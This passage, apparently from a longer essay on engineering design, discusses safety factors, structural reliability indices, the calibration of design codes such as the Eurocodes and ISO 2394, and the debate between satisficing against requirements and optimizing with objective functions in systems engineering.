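The two NASA papers contradict each other on the first three rows. Zipay and colleagues have the better case on loads, since the factor came from measurements of how hard pilots flew. Their claim about analysis fits the history less well. In 1939 an Air Corps official considered lowering the factor but decided against it after hearing that the factor covered fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis, and other uncertainties.

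Part of the disagreement is probably about what "cover" means. Extra strength helps against any error that is small enough, whatever its cause, but each error leaves less strength to absorb the others. Suppose a part has only 80 percent of the strength an analyst calculated. With a calculated factor of 1.5, it will break at 1.2 times the limit load, so it will survive a load 15 percent above the limit but not one 30 percent above. An engineer who treats the factor as an allowance for careless analysis uses up strength that the pilot may need in a storm. The strict list of Zipay and colleagues makes good sense as advice about what engineers may rely on, but it is too narrow as a description of what the extra strength can do.

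### Two airliners past their limit loads

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines lost power. The captain failed to correct for the uneven thrust, and the plane rolled over and dived. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. The plane reached peak accelerations of 4.8 g and 5.1 g, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The forces permanently bent the wings upward by two to three inches at the tips and tore large pieces off the horizontal tail. The crew landed in San Francisco, with two of the 274 people on board seriously injured.

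Those peaks are about twice the American limit of 2.5 g that Ebner gives for heavy transports, and above the ultimate figure of 3.75 g. The wings may not have carried more than their ultimate load, however, because the load on a wing depends on the airplane's weight as well as its acceleration, and this airplane had burned most of its fuel near the end of a long flight. The damage to the tail shows that an airplane can survive a load above the limit and still need major repairs before it can fly again.

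On March 5, 1966, a Boeing 707 of the British airline BOAC broke up in severe turbulence near Mount Fuji, shortly after leaving Tokyo. All 113 passengers and 11 crew members died, according to EUMeTrain, a training project for weather forecasters. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-436 G-APFE, Saturday 5 March 1966* quotes the official cause, a gust load "considerably in excess of the design limit."

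Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up after exceeding their limit loads between 1963 and 1991, most of them in storms, and describe three that survived. The lists are incomplete, so one cannot use them to estimate how often the safety factor of 1.5 saves an airplane. They do show that 1.5 is a compromise, since a higher factor would save some aircraft that 1.5 does not, but would add weight on every flight.

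### Dangers without a probability

If engineers knew how likely each load was, they could calculate how much each safety factor reduces the risk of failure. Zipay and colleagues sketch a simple model in which every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load and loads follow a bell curve centered on zero. Suppose the limit load lies three standard deviations from zero. With no safety factor, about one load in 740 would break the structure. That falls to one in 11,000 with a factor of 1.25, one in 75,000 with 1.4, and one in 290,000 with 1.5. They present this only as an illustration, since many other things affect reliability.

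Hansson doubts that such probabilities are enough. He uses decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they don't know them or know them too imprecisely. Engineers designing something new face both. They may know from experience how often a certain valve fails, but not how people will behave around a new machine. Some drivers, for example, have responded to better brakes by driving faster or braking later.

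Even where engineers have data, they seldom have enough to judge rare events. They often cannot tell from tests which of several mathematical curves describes a material's strength. For a material with an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, two common curves, the gamma and the lognormal, both put about a third of all samples below 90, and it would take a great many tests to tell them apart there. But the gamma curve puts about one sample in 21,000 below 40, while the lognormal puts about one in 340,000 there. An engineer who chose the wrong curve could therefore misjudge the chance of such a weak sample by a factor of 16 without any sign of the error in her data.

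More basically, Hansson argues that the calculation itself may be mistaken. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and should be left out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

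A defender of probabilities could answer that this doubt can itself be expressed as a probability. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is worthless and the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the analysis gave, and the lifeboats may now be worth their cost. Hansson would reply that nobody has grounds for putting the chance of a worthless analysis at one in a thousand. He finds it difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

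Some engineers have wanted to replace the conventional safety factor altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, for example, argues for using the probability of failure instead. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, see the two methods as complementary. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how well a safety measure works, while safety factors deal with dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

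Hansson makes a good case for keeping some reserve against unknown dangers, but his argument doesn't establish how large that reserve should be. Engineers who can't assign a probability to a danger can't calculate whether it calls for a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.0. The Air Corps settled the question by looking at what had worked, which is reasonable for airplanes that resemble earlier ones but less so for a radically new design.

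### Rules for deciding

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, ask what kind of rule a safety factor is. They begin with the advice to stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who follows it counts to three and watches the road, without estimating the chance of a crash or weighing it against the value of arriving early.

Philosophers distinguish a decision method, a procedure for reaching a decision, from a criterion of rightness, which determines whether a decision was right. Many who believe that a rational person maximizes expected utility mean it as a criterion of rightness and don't expect anyone to do the calculation while driving. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that safety-factor rules are better understood as decision methods. The three-second rule is useful because it usually leads to sensible driving, but a three-second gap to the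 car ahead can still be wrong, for instance on ice.

A rule of this kind incorporates earlier judgments. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that one might defend three seconds by arguing that two leaves too little time for people with slow reactions, four is unnecessary if three is safe enough, and 2.9999 is too awkward to use. The airplane factor of 1.5 likewise reflects both what pilots did in the 1920s and what the services would accept in weight and performance.

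The rule is only a method, so it can also give the wrong answer. Clausen and Cantwell illustrate this with an invented example from toxicology, where scientists often take the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals and divide it by ten to get a safe dose for people. In the example, rats tolerate 4 milligrams per kilogram of a substance, so any dose below 0.4 counts as safe for people. But a statistical analysis of the same data shows only that the highest harmless dose for people is between about 0.15 and 33. Doses between about 0.15 and 0.4 therefore count as safe under the rule, even though the data can't show that they are. People use the rule because they often have to give an answer before better data arrive.

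Meeting the safety factor of 1.5 is good evidence that an aircraft structure is strong enough, but does not guarantee it. The evidence is strongest for the kinds of aircraft and flying that the number came from.

### Margins and stopping

Clausen and Cantwell describe safety-factor rules as "satisficing with respect to safety," because they define what counts as safe enough. This can describe how someone chooses the number: a person who settles on a three-second gap between cars has accepted an adequate level of safety without looking for the highest. But people who follow the rule are not necessarily satisficers, since a driver can keep three seconds behind the car in front and still look for the fastest route home.

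A factor of safety changes the threshold a design must reach. Satisficing means ending the search once a design reaches that threshold. An engineer can adopt either without the other. Suppose a catalogue lists four brackets that can hold 22,000, 36,000, 30,000 and 20,000 pounds, in that order, and that stronger brackets weigh more. The limit load is again 20,000 pounds. The table shows the strength of the bracket an engineer would choose in each case.

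| How the engineer chooses | No factor: 20,000 lb required | Factor of 1.5: 30,000 lb required |
|---|---|---|
| First bracket that passes | 22,000 lb | 36,000 lb |
| Lightest bracket that passes | 20,000 lb | 30,000 lb |

An engineer who minimizes a bracket's weight with a safety factor of 1.5 ends up with a much stronger bracket than a satisficer who uses no factor. The minimum-weight bracket has a margin of safety of zero because it only just meets the strength requirement, but that requirement includes the factor, so the bracket can still carry 1.5 times its limit load.

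Zipay and colleagues recommend a similar combination. They oppose lowering the safety factor to save weight and suggest other methods, such as tighter manufacturing tolerances and computer programs that optimize the structure. These programs treat the factor as a constraint and search for the lightest structure that satisfies it. Saving weight is worth some effort because removing it late in a project cost about $10,000 a pound on Apollo and $50,000 a pound on the Shuttle.

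Simon's house seller is a satisficer with no margin. He accepts the first offer that meets his aspiration level of $15,000, and nothing in the theory requires him to set that level above what he needs. If he needs $15,000 to pay a debt and holds out for $16,500 in case the lawyers' fees are higher than expected, he has added a margin of 10 percent, but he still accepts the first offer that reaches the new figure.

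According to Premise 1 of the argument from engineering, engineers accept a design once it meets its requirements with some margin, and then look no further. This combines these two habits, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. The China Airlines 747 had spare strength because the rules required it to withstand more than its limit load. The rules would have required the same strength whether Boeing's engineers had stopped at the first wing that met them or spent years looking for the lightest one that did.

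## How design codes set the acceptable minimum

Boeing's engineers got their required strength from a design code, a published set of rules, often with legal force, that defines when a design is acceptable. An engineer can stop at the code's minimum because its writers have already decided how much strength is enough, partly by calculating how likely structures are to fail and partly by keeping what has worked before.

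### From one safety factor to several

Most older building codes set an allowable stress, which was the material's strength divided by a single safety factor, and engineers kept the calculated stress under the expected loads below it. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) describes how code writers adjusted such factors over time. In the early 20th century, the British factor for the steel bars in reinforced concrete was 2.0. Steel was scarce during the Second World War, so the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for parts in bending and 1.8 for parts in direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

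A single safety factor treats all loads alike, although engineers can calculate the weight of a concrete floor much more accurately than the weight of the crowd that will stand on it. Modern codes therefore use several partial factors, one for each kind of load and others for strength. Engineers check the structure against each limit state, a condition beyond which it no longer does its job, such as collapse or too much sagging. The American version of this approach is called load and resistance factor design. In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju trace limit-state design to the Soviet engineer N. S. Streletzki.

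For a steel rod in tension, the main American check is

0.9 × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load.

The dead load is the weight of the structure, and the live load is mostly people and furniture. The table compares two rods that each carry 30 kips in total.

| Load on the rod | Strength needed with one factor of 1.7 | Strength needed with partial factors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kips dead, 5 kips live | 51 kips | 42 kips |
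| 5 kips dead, 25 kips live | 51 kips | 51 kips |

The partial factors save steel in the first rod, where most of the load is predictable.

Under the Eurocodes, Europe's common structural codes, engineers multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads such as wind and snow by 1.5. They divide the strength by a factor that depends on the material. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) gives this factor as 1.0 for structural steel, 1.15 for reinforcing bars and 1.5 for concrete. The values to which engineers apply these factors are already cautious. For concrete, they start with a strength that 95 percent of samples exceed.

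Aerospace engineers still mostly use a single safety factor, but Larsen and Raju describe an exception in the lighter external tank NASA designed for the Space Shuttle. Engineers applied a factor of 1.25 to highly predictable loads, such as steady thrust, and 1.4 to the rest. If 75 percent of the load was predictable, the combined factor was 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4, or about 1.29. Using two factors was one of the changes that took 6,000 pounds off the tank.

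### The reliability index

To choose partial factors, code writers need a measure of safety that takes uncertainty into account. The usual one is the reliability index, the distance between mean strength and mean load, measured in standard deviations of their difference:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_strength² + σ_load²).

Suppose a part's strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, and its load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If strength and load are independent, the difference between them has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(225 + 400), or 25, so the reliability index is 50/25, or 2. If both are also normally distributed, the load will exceed the strength about 2.3 percent of the time.

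Now suppose better quality control and better control of the loads halve both standard deviations. The index rises to 50/12.5, or 4, and the probability of failure falls to about 3 in 100,000. The ratio of mean strength to mean load is 1.5 in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from the safety factor alone whether a part fails one time in 44 or almost never. To reach an index of 4 without reducing the scatter, the engineer would have to raise the mean strength to 200, a safety factor of 2.0.

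*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) proposes replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure. Its reasoning is that strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single safety factor gives only the middle of that ratio's distribution.

The probability of failure, however, depends heavily on the assumed curves. For its steel code, the United States used an index based on the logarithm of strength over load, which suits quantities that can't fall below zero. With the smaller scatter, that formula gives an index of about 3.6 instead of 4, and a failure probability of 14 in 100,000 instead of 3. An index is therefore most useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) says that engineers generally treat these probabilities as degrees of belief because they lack the data to treat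 them as frequencies.

### Calibrating the factors

Practising engineers seldom calculate a reliability index. In a process called calibration, code writers do the calculations in advance and choose partial factors that should give an acceptable index when engineers apply them.

A code writer can turn a target index into two factors, one for load and one for strength. For the part with the larger scatter, a target index of 4 requires a mean strength of 200. This part is most likely to fail when the load rises from its mean of 100 to 164 and the strength is only 164. The code writer can therefore multiply the mean load by 1.64. For strength, codes usually start from the value that 95 percent of samples exceed, which is about 175 here, and dividing that by 1.07 gives 164. The load gets the larger factor because it varies more and because its starting value is less cautious.

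A different part would need different factors, but a code has to use one set for a great many structures. Code writers usually proceed as follows:

1. They choose a target index.
2. They pick a sample of typical structures and give more weight to the common ones.
3. They design each structure so that it just meets the code, and calculate its index.
4. They adjust the factors until the indices are, on the whole, as close as possible to the target.

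Köhler and colleagues did this for the second generation of the Eurocodes, with a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years. Their 810 design cases covered steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminum and foundations under different loads. Concrete beams made up 40 percent of the total weighting and aluminum beams less than 2 percent. With the existing factors and the simplest of the Eurocodes' three rules for combining loads, the index averaged 3.74. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which means that some designs that just met the code had a 1 in 120 chance of failing within 50 years, and others 1 in 290,000.

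Much of the spread arises because the code applies the same factor to wind, snow and the load from people and furniture, although some of these loads are harder to predict than others. Köhler and colleagues then fitted a separate factor to each load by minimizing the squared distance from the target.

| Load | Existing factor | Refitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
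| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| People and furniture | 1.5 | 1.60 |

The refitted factors cut the standard deviation of the indices from 0.46 to 0.24. Köhler and colleagues call the new factors preliminary and warn against taking the absolute values too literally. The spread between cases depends less on the assumptions than the average does. Engineers have used the existing rules for about 20 years, and nobody has reported higher failure rates in countries that chose the rules with lower calculated indices.

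Calibration involves optimization, but code writers also satisfice. In the procedure Larsen and Raju describe, code writers try formats in order of increasing complexity to find the simplest one that comes close enough to the target. A more detailed code could match the target better but would be harder to use. The work is still slow; the American code for steel buildings took seven years of research.

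### Current targets

The Eurocode sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures such as homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The target falls to 3.3 where the consequences of failure are small, as for farm buildings, and rises to 4.3 where they are large, as for bridges and public buildings. The corresponding targets for a single year are 4.7, 4.2 and 5.2.

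The international standard ISO 2394 also takes into account the cost of making a structure safer. *Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025) gives the standard's targets for one year.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, uses the same table, and its *Target Reliability* lists a reliability index of 4.2 as the most common case. That is a failure probability of about 1 in 75,000 a year. The Eurocode's index of 4.7 for ordinary structures is about 1 in 770,000, so the failure probabilities the two standards accept differ by a factor of about ten.

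### Weighing cost against risk

ISO 2394 varies its targets with the cost of safety because they come from an economic calculation. Rüdiger Rackwitz, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich, held that optimization is the basis of code-making. Rackwitz (2003), in *Risk Control and Optimization for Structural Facilities*, calls a structure optimal if it maximizes

Z = B − C − D,

where B is the benefit of having the structure, C the cost of designing and building it, and D the expected cost of failure. Costs that may arise decades later count for less, at a rate of interest. Z should also be positive for everyone involved, including the owner, the builder, the users and society.

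A simplified example, which ignores interest, shows how this produces a target. Suppose a collapse would cost $20 million and each additional point on the reliability index adds $50,000 to construction costs. The benefit is the same however strong the building is, so the best design has the lowest total cost.

| Reliability index | Cost of strength | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
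| 2.0 | $100,000 | $455,000 | $555,000 |
| 3.0 | $150,000 | $27,000 | $177,000 |
| 3.2 | $160,000 | $14,000 | $174,000 |
| 4.0 | $200,000 | $600 | $200,600 |

The best index is about 3.2, because beyond that, extra strength costs more than the losses it prevents. If each point cost $500,000 instead, the best index would be about 2.4, and at $5,000 it would be about 3.8. The ISO table has the same pattern, with lower targets where safety is expensive. *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ISO targets were based on results Rackwitz published in 2000.

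On this account, the code writer sets the "good enough" level by optimizing. A designer who stops at a reliability index of 3.2 is satisficing, but that is the right place to stop because the code writer has already weighed cost against risk. Köhler describes the process as a game between the code writer and chance. The code writer picks a target reliability, chance determines which structure is built, a designer gives it exactly that reliability, and chance determines what happens to it. The code writer has to pick the target that works out best on average, without knowing which structures people will build.

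The calculation has to include deaths, which makes many people uneasy. Rackwitz preferred to speak of what it costs to save a life, not of what a life is worth. He saw building codes as an investment in saving lives, and argued that if the money could save more lives elsewhere, such as in medical care or road safety, it should go there. *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* (Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) points out that targets from monetary optimization do not guarantee that people are acceptably safe. ISO 2394 therefore also constrains the economic optimum with minimum annual reliability indices of 3.1 where saving lives is relatively expensive, 3.7 where the cost is moderate and 4.2 where it is low.

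### Fitting codes to past practice

Most codes did not get their targets from a calculation like this one. Teichgräber explains that code writers typically set the target to the average reliability of structures designed under the existing code, rather than asking how safe buildings should be. They then choose new factors that preserve that average.

The United States did much the same when it introduced load and resistance factor design. Larsen and Raju report that the code writers took existing practice as their guide, assuming it was safe and economical. The code writers chose a reliability index of 3.0 for structural members and 4.5 for connectors, the kind of part that failed at the Hyatt. Galambos, an engineer who helped develop the method, wrote that the older safety factors had evolved from past successes and failures and from research. According to the Eurocodes' basic standard,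 its partial factors also come mainly from long experience of building.

Vrouwenvelder notes that the Eurocode targets do not vary with the cost of safety, though in theory they should, and that the code does not specify whether they are based on economics or on human safety. He concludes that setting targets is "still an unsolved problem" for code makers.

A supporter of Rackwitz could reply that past practice also reflects cost. British engineers moved from a factor of 2.0 to 1.7 because steel was scarce and the lower factors turned out to be adequate, which looks like a slow search for the cheapest safe value. But experience is much better at revealing factors that are too low than factors that are too high, because structures built with too low a factor eventually fall down, while those built with too high a factor stand and cost more than necessary, and nobody may notice. *Risk Analysis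 in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength they have. Köhler and colleagues accept that low failure rates show the codes keep people safe, but argue that the codes still use money and materials inefficiently.

Optimization has its own weakness because it needs a figure for the cost of failure. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* argues that the formal cost of failure can differ by several orders of magnitude between two code formats that are about equally justifiable. Code writers could therefore get very different answers by putting the same realistic cost into each format.

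Rackwitz's view explains what a target should achieve more convincingly than it explains how the codes in use developed. Experience mostly set the overall level of safety, and optimization then helped to distribute it more evenly among structures. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) report in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that the discussion continues with the second generation of the Eurocodes. In Britain, the first generation remains in force until March 30, 2028. The standards body BSI advises engineers to combine rules from the two generations only if they are satisfied that the result is no less reliable than the minimum set by the first generation.

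### Hidden safety

A structure that just meets the code is often stronger than the engineer calculated, because the standard formulas tend to underestimate strength. Engineers call this hidden safety. In the figures that Köhler and colleagues use, steel beams are on average 15 percent stronger in bending than the standard formula predicts, and aluminum beams are 27 percent stronger.

Teichgräber points out that engineers can ignore hidden safety as long as everyone uses the standard formulas. Problems arise when someone replaces a formula with a more accurate one without adjusting the safety factors. The new formula makes the structure more reliable by reducing uncertainty, but it also makes it less reliable by removing the hidden safety.

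In the earlier example, suppose the old formula predicts a mean strength of 150, but the true mean is 15 percent higher, or 172.5. With standard deviations of 15 for strength and 20 for load, the true index is 72.5/25, or 2.9, and about 1 part in 540 fails. An engineer with an accurate formula sees the extra strength and trims the part until its true mean is 150. If the scatter stays the same, the index drops to 2 and 1 part in 44 fails. Even if the better formula cuts the standard deviation of strength from 15 to 5, the index is only about 2.4, and 1 part in 130 fails. The better calculation has led to a less reliable part with the same safety factor. Strong optimization can use up hidden reserves in the same way.

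The remedy is to recalibrate the factor together with the formula. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) did this for shear in reinforced concrete. A Eurocode formula needed a factor of 1.53 to reach the same reliability target that a more accurate formula from another code reached with 1.36. The study also found that the factor in the current Eurocode was about 20 percent too low for its formula, so engineers can't assume that a code always includes hidden extra strength.

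### A lower factor for pressure vessels

Code writers sometimes reduce a safety factor because engineers have learned to build better. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes the main US code for boilers and pressure vessels. The code's ordinary rules set the wall thickness with a simple calculation and rely on the safety factor and detailed design rules to cover local stresses, so designers don't have to analyze every one in detail. For many years, the allowable stress could not exceed the steel's tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by 4.0. *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (Hendrix Group Reporter, 2000) reports that the 1999 Addenda lowered this factor to 3.5.

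The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) had reviewed the evidence on such margins the year before. It covered burst tests, failure records, improved materials, advances in welding and inspection, and other countries' codes. Its results also led to proposals to lower the margins in the code's alternative rules (Division 2) in stages from 3.0 to as little as 1.8.

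For a steel with a tensile strength of 70 ksi, lowering the tensile safety factor from 4 to 3.5 raised the allowable stress from 17.5 to 20 ksi, so a vessel wall could be about an eighth thinner. But the code still limited stress to the yield strength divided by 1.5. If the same steel yielded at 25 ksi, this limit would hold the stress to 16.7 ksi, and the wall could not be any thinner than before. The committee also kept the limits for vessels hot enough that steel slowly stretches under a steady load.

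### What the probabilities leave out

Partial factors already combine safety factors with probability, since code writers use probabilities to set the size of the factors that engineers apply. Doorn and Hansson would keep both safety factors and probability. They object to relying on probability alone because in most applications engineers can't get objective figures for the probability of failure or the value of the damage. Rackwitz's calculation needs both figures. The objection is weaker for ordinary beams, where engineers have a lot of data on materials and loads.

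In his survey of the field, Vrouwenvelder lists design errors, construction errors and miscommunication among the foreseeable dangers, but says that methods for predicting human error are still far from being integrated with structural reliability analysis. Engineers rely on quality assurance for these dangers instead. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur went further, arguing that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the real risk. They believed that adjusting the factors affects economy and everyday performance, while gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public.

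Codes address unforeseen dangers through robustness requirements, which aim to stop local damage, whatever its cause, from spreading until the whole structure collapses. An engineer can check what happens if a column is lost without knowing how likely that is, or whether a truck or a gas explosion would cause it.

Larsen and Raju explain that early in a spacecraft project, when models of the vehicle are still crude, engineers generally multiply the predicted loads by at least 1.5, on top of the ordinary safety factor. Engineers reduce this extra factor as the design matures and drop it once they have built the structure, checked the model against it and settled the loads. Larsen and Raju call the factor empirical and arbitrary, and think it adds weight that engineers may never be able to remove. They suggest varying the uncertain properties of the model instead, for example by shifting its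 vibration frequencies up and down by 15 percent, and designing for the worst result. This adds strength only to the parts that are sensitive to the change, but it misses any uncertainty that engineers don't think to vary.

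## The dispute over requirements and objective functions

Design codes supply only some of the requirements an engineer must meet. On a large project, such as an aircraft or a satellite, many come from the customer, and senior engineers divide them among the teams that design the parts. Since the 1990s some engineers have argued for replacing most requirements with an objective function, so that teams look for the best system instead of one that only meets the requirements.

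### How requirements reach the parts

Systems engineering is the standard method for designing large systems. Quinn (2017), in *A Value Approach To Complex System Design Utilising A Non-Rigid Solution Space*, describes the US Department of Defense's version. Customers start with vague wishes, such as a fast, affordable aircraft, and engineers turn these into testable requirements. They then divide the system into smaller and smaller parts and pass the requirements down one level at a time.

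Some requirements pass unchanged from one level of the design to the next. For instance, those about an aircraft's communications go straight to the team that designs the communications equipment. Engineers divide other requirements among subsystems. If a system with three subsystems may weigh at most 1,000 kg, their teams might get limits of 300, 500 and 200 kg. A military aircraft has seven to ten such levels and thousands of components.

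This arrangement lets the teams work at the same time without consulting each other, because the whole system stays within 1,000 kg if every team stays within its share. Each team also knows when it has finished. The limits can also change. According to SEBoK's *Global Positioning System II*, a case study in an online guide to systems engineering, requirements must reach every component, but engineers should revise any that prove too expensive to meet.

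The National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, gives the example of a car transmission that must cost less than $700, last more than 200,000 miles and be more than 99 percent efficient. Under these requirements, a transmission that costs $701 fails however long it lasts. An objective function would combine cost, life and efficiency into one score, so a longer life could make up for the extra dollar.

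Quinn argues that requirements shift designers' attention from finding the best system for the customer to finding one that complies. Requirements may also rule out a system that is slightly over its weight limit but costs far less than any other. *Value driven engineering design* adds that the customer's original intent becomes harder to see as requirements are passed down from level to level, so a system can meet all of them and still disappoint the customer.

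### Two teams that meet their limits

Quinn gives an example of two teams that each improve their own part but together make the system worse. The table uses the changes in weight and cost from that example, but the limits and starting designs are invented.

| | Part A | Part B | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 120 lb, $5,000 | 85 lb, $9,000 | 205 lb, $14,000 |
| First designs | 100 lb, $5,400 | 100 lb, $8,000 | 200 lb, $13,400 |
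| Final designs | 120 lb, $5,000 | 85 lb, $9,000 | 205 lb, $14,000 |

Suppose the first design for part A is $400 over its cost limit, so its team switches to a material that saves $400 but adds 20 pounds. The first design for part B is 15 pounds over its weight limit, and its team spends $1,000 to remove the excess. Both parts now meet their limits, but the system is 5 pounds heavier and $600 more expensive than with the first designs, which together already met the limits for the whole system. The chief engineer could have kept the first designs by moving $400 of the cost allowance from B to A and 15 pounds of the weight allowance from A to B. Such trades are much harder to find in a system with thousands of parts.

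Value-driven design, which the aerospace engineers Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth did much to develop, tries to avoid such losses. Engineers first build a value model, a formula that turns the attributes of the whole system into a single figure. For an airliner, this may be the most that airlines would pay for it minus the cost of building it. The engineers choose the overall concept with the highest value, then calculate how much the value changes when each attribute changes slightly. If V is the value and x₁, x₂ and so on are the attributes,

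change in V ≈ a₁ × (change in x₁) + a₂ × (change in x₂) + …

Each coefficient a is in effect a price, and every team uses the same prices. Suppose each extra pound costs the owner $50 in fuel over the system's life. Every team then tries to minimize cost + $50 × weight in pounds.

| | First design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | $10,400 | $11,000 |
| Part B | $13,000 | $13,250 |

Both teams now keep their first designs. Even a wrong price would prevent this particular loss, because no single price would lead both teams to make their changes. Team A gains by adding weight only if a pound is worth less than $20, and team B gains by removing it only if a pound is worth more than about $67. A wrong price can still do harm. At $100 a pound, team B would spend $1,000 to save 15 pounds that are really worth $750.

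The prices are also reliable only for small changes to parts that don't affect each other much. A lighter wing might allow a smaller engine, and the wing team's formula might not account for that. Hulse, Hoyle and Tumer (2019), in *Ethics and Strategy in Decision-Based Design Frameworks*, report that separate designers can improve their own parts in ways that make the whole system worse, even when their incentives agree. They need to coordinate, which is some of the work that separate limits were meant to avoid.

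### Cost overruns and a satellite exercise

The National Science Foundation reports that large systems for the Department of Defense and NASA exceed their development and manufacturing budgets by an average of about 50 percent. It mentions preliminary research suggesting that objective functions could prevent most of these overruns and delays, which cost tens of billions of dollars a year. In *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, Abbas and Cadenbach (2018) cite studies suggesting that current systems engineering contributes to delays and overruns of $150 million a day, or about $55 billion a year, at the Department of Defense alone.

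These figures show that large projects have a serious problem, but they are weak evidence that requirements cause it. All large design projects use requirements, including those that finish on budget, so there is no comparison group without them. An overrun also depends on the original budget. If officials approve a satellite at $2 billion when it was always going to cost $3 billion, the program will overrun by 50 percent under any design method. Other researchers blame the growing complexity of systems, or requirements that are unclear and keep changing. The second explanation could be a reason to write better requirements instead of abandoning them.

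Requirements could still cause part of the problem, because a team that narrowly misses a limit may spend a great deal to meet it, as team B did. But the 50 percent average doesn't separate that kind of waste from bad estimates, changes of plan or ordinary technical trouble.

In 2006, supporters of value-driven design applied it to a GPS satellite in a workshop exercise. The exercise illustrates the method on a realistic system, but a workshop can't show whether the method would keep a satellite program on budget through years of development.

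The National Science Foundation sponsored another workshop in Fort Worth, Texas, in September 2010, where academics and practicing engineers debated the two approaches. By the end, everyone on the side of objective functions and almost everyone who had been asked to argue for requirements preferred objective functions. They thought objective functions gave engineers clearer guidance and that requirements probably rule out the best designs of complex systems. The result is striking because people rarely abandon their side in a debate, but it is still a matter of opinion. The Value-Driven Design Institute, which held the grant for the workshop, had an obvious interest in the answer. According to the workshop's report, many details of how to pass down objective functions also remained to be worked out.

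Companies have since taken some interest. Bertoni, Bertoni and Murat Hakki (2019), in *Value Driven Design Revisited*, reviewed 71 papers on value-driven design and found that industry had helped produce about a third of them, with Airbus and Rolls-Royce among the most active firms. But they wrote that value-driven projects struggle to communicate their benefits and to show that value models can solve actual problems. The example of parts A and B is therefore a better argument for value-driven design than the overrun figures. It identifies a real kind of waste, though it doesn't show how common that waste is.

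### Hazelrigg's rational designer

The engineer George Hazelrigg made a more general case against good-enough specifications. His *A Framework for Decision-Based Engineering Design* (1998) treats design as decision-making and bases it on a set of axioms. In his view, a rational designer chooses the design with the highest expected utility. This rules out some popular methods, including quality function deployment, which uses a chart to turn customers' wishes into priorities for engineers.

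Abbas and Cadenbach present the axioms as five rules. Suppose a firm's new product may earn $10 million, $4 million or nothing.

1. The firm can list the possible outcomes of each design and give each a probability.
2. It can rank the outcomes from best to worst.
3. It can name a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is exactly as attractive as the middle one. Suppose it regards a 60 percent chance of $10 million, and otherwise nothing, as equal to a certain $4 million. The $4 million then has a utility of 0.6.
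4. It is willing to exchange the certain $4 million for that gamble wherever it occurs.
5. If two gambles have the same two prizes, it takes the one with the better chance of the better prize.

These rules reduce every design to a chance of winning $10 million, and that chance is the design's expected utility.

| Design | Chance of $10 million | Chance of $4 million | Chance of nothing | Expected utility |
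|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Y | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Z | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.62 |

A satisficing firm that accepts anything above 0.45 might stop at design X. By its own preferences, it would then be settling for a 50 percent chance of the top prize when it could have had the equivalent of a 62 percent chance.

This argument is hard to reject if the firm already has all three designs. But the rules only cover the choice between existing designs, and the first rule assumes that the firm can list their outcomes and probabilities. They do not specify how long an engineer with only design X should look for design Z.

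Simon supplied arguments to both sides. He endorsed utility theory as a framework for "rational choice among given alternatives" and wanted engineers to learn optimization. But he expected them to satisfice where optimizing is too hard, which amounts to designing to meet requirements.

Supporters of value-driven design face the same difficulty in deciding when to stop. Quinn considers three rules: stop when the value has risen by a chosen percentage, after a chosen number of attempts without improvement, or when the time and money run out. The first is an aspiration level in Simon's sense, applied to the system's total value instead of to each attribute. An engineer can therefore use an objective function and still satisfice. She would avoid the loss on parts A and B, but might never find the best system.

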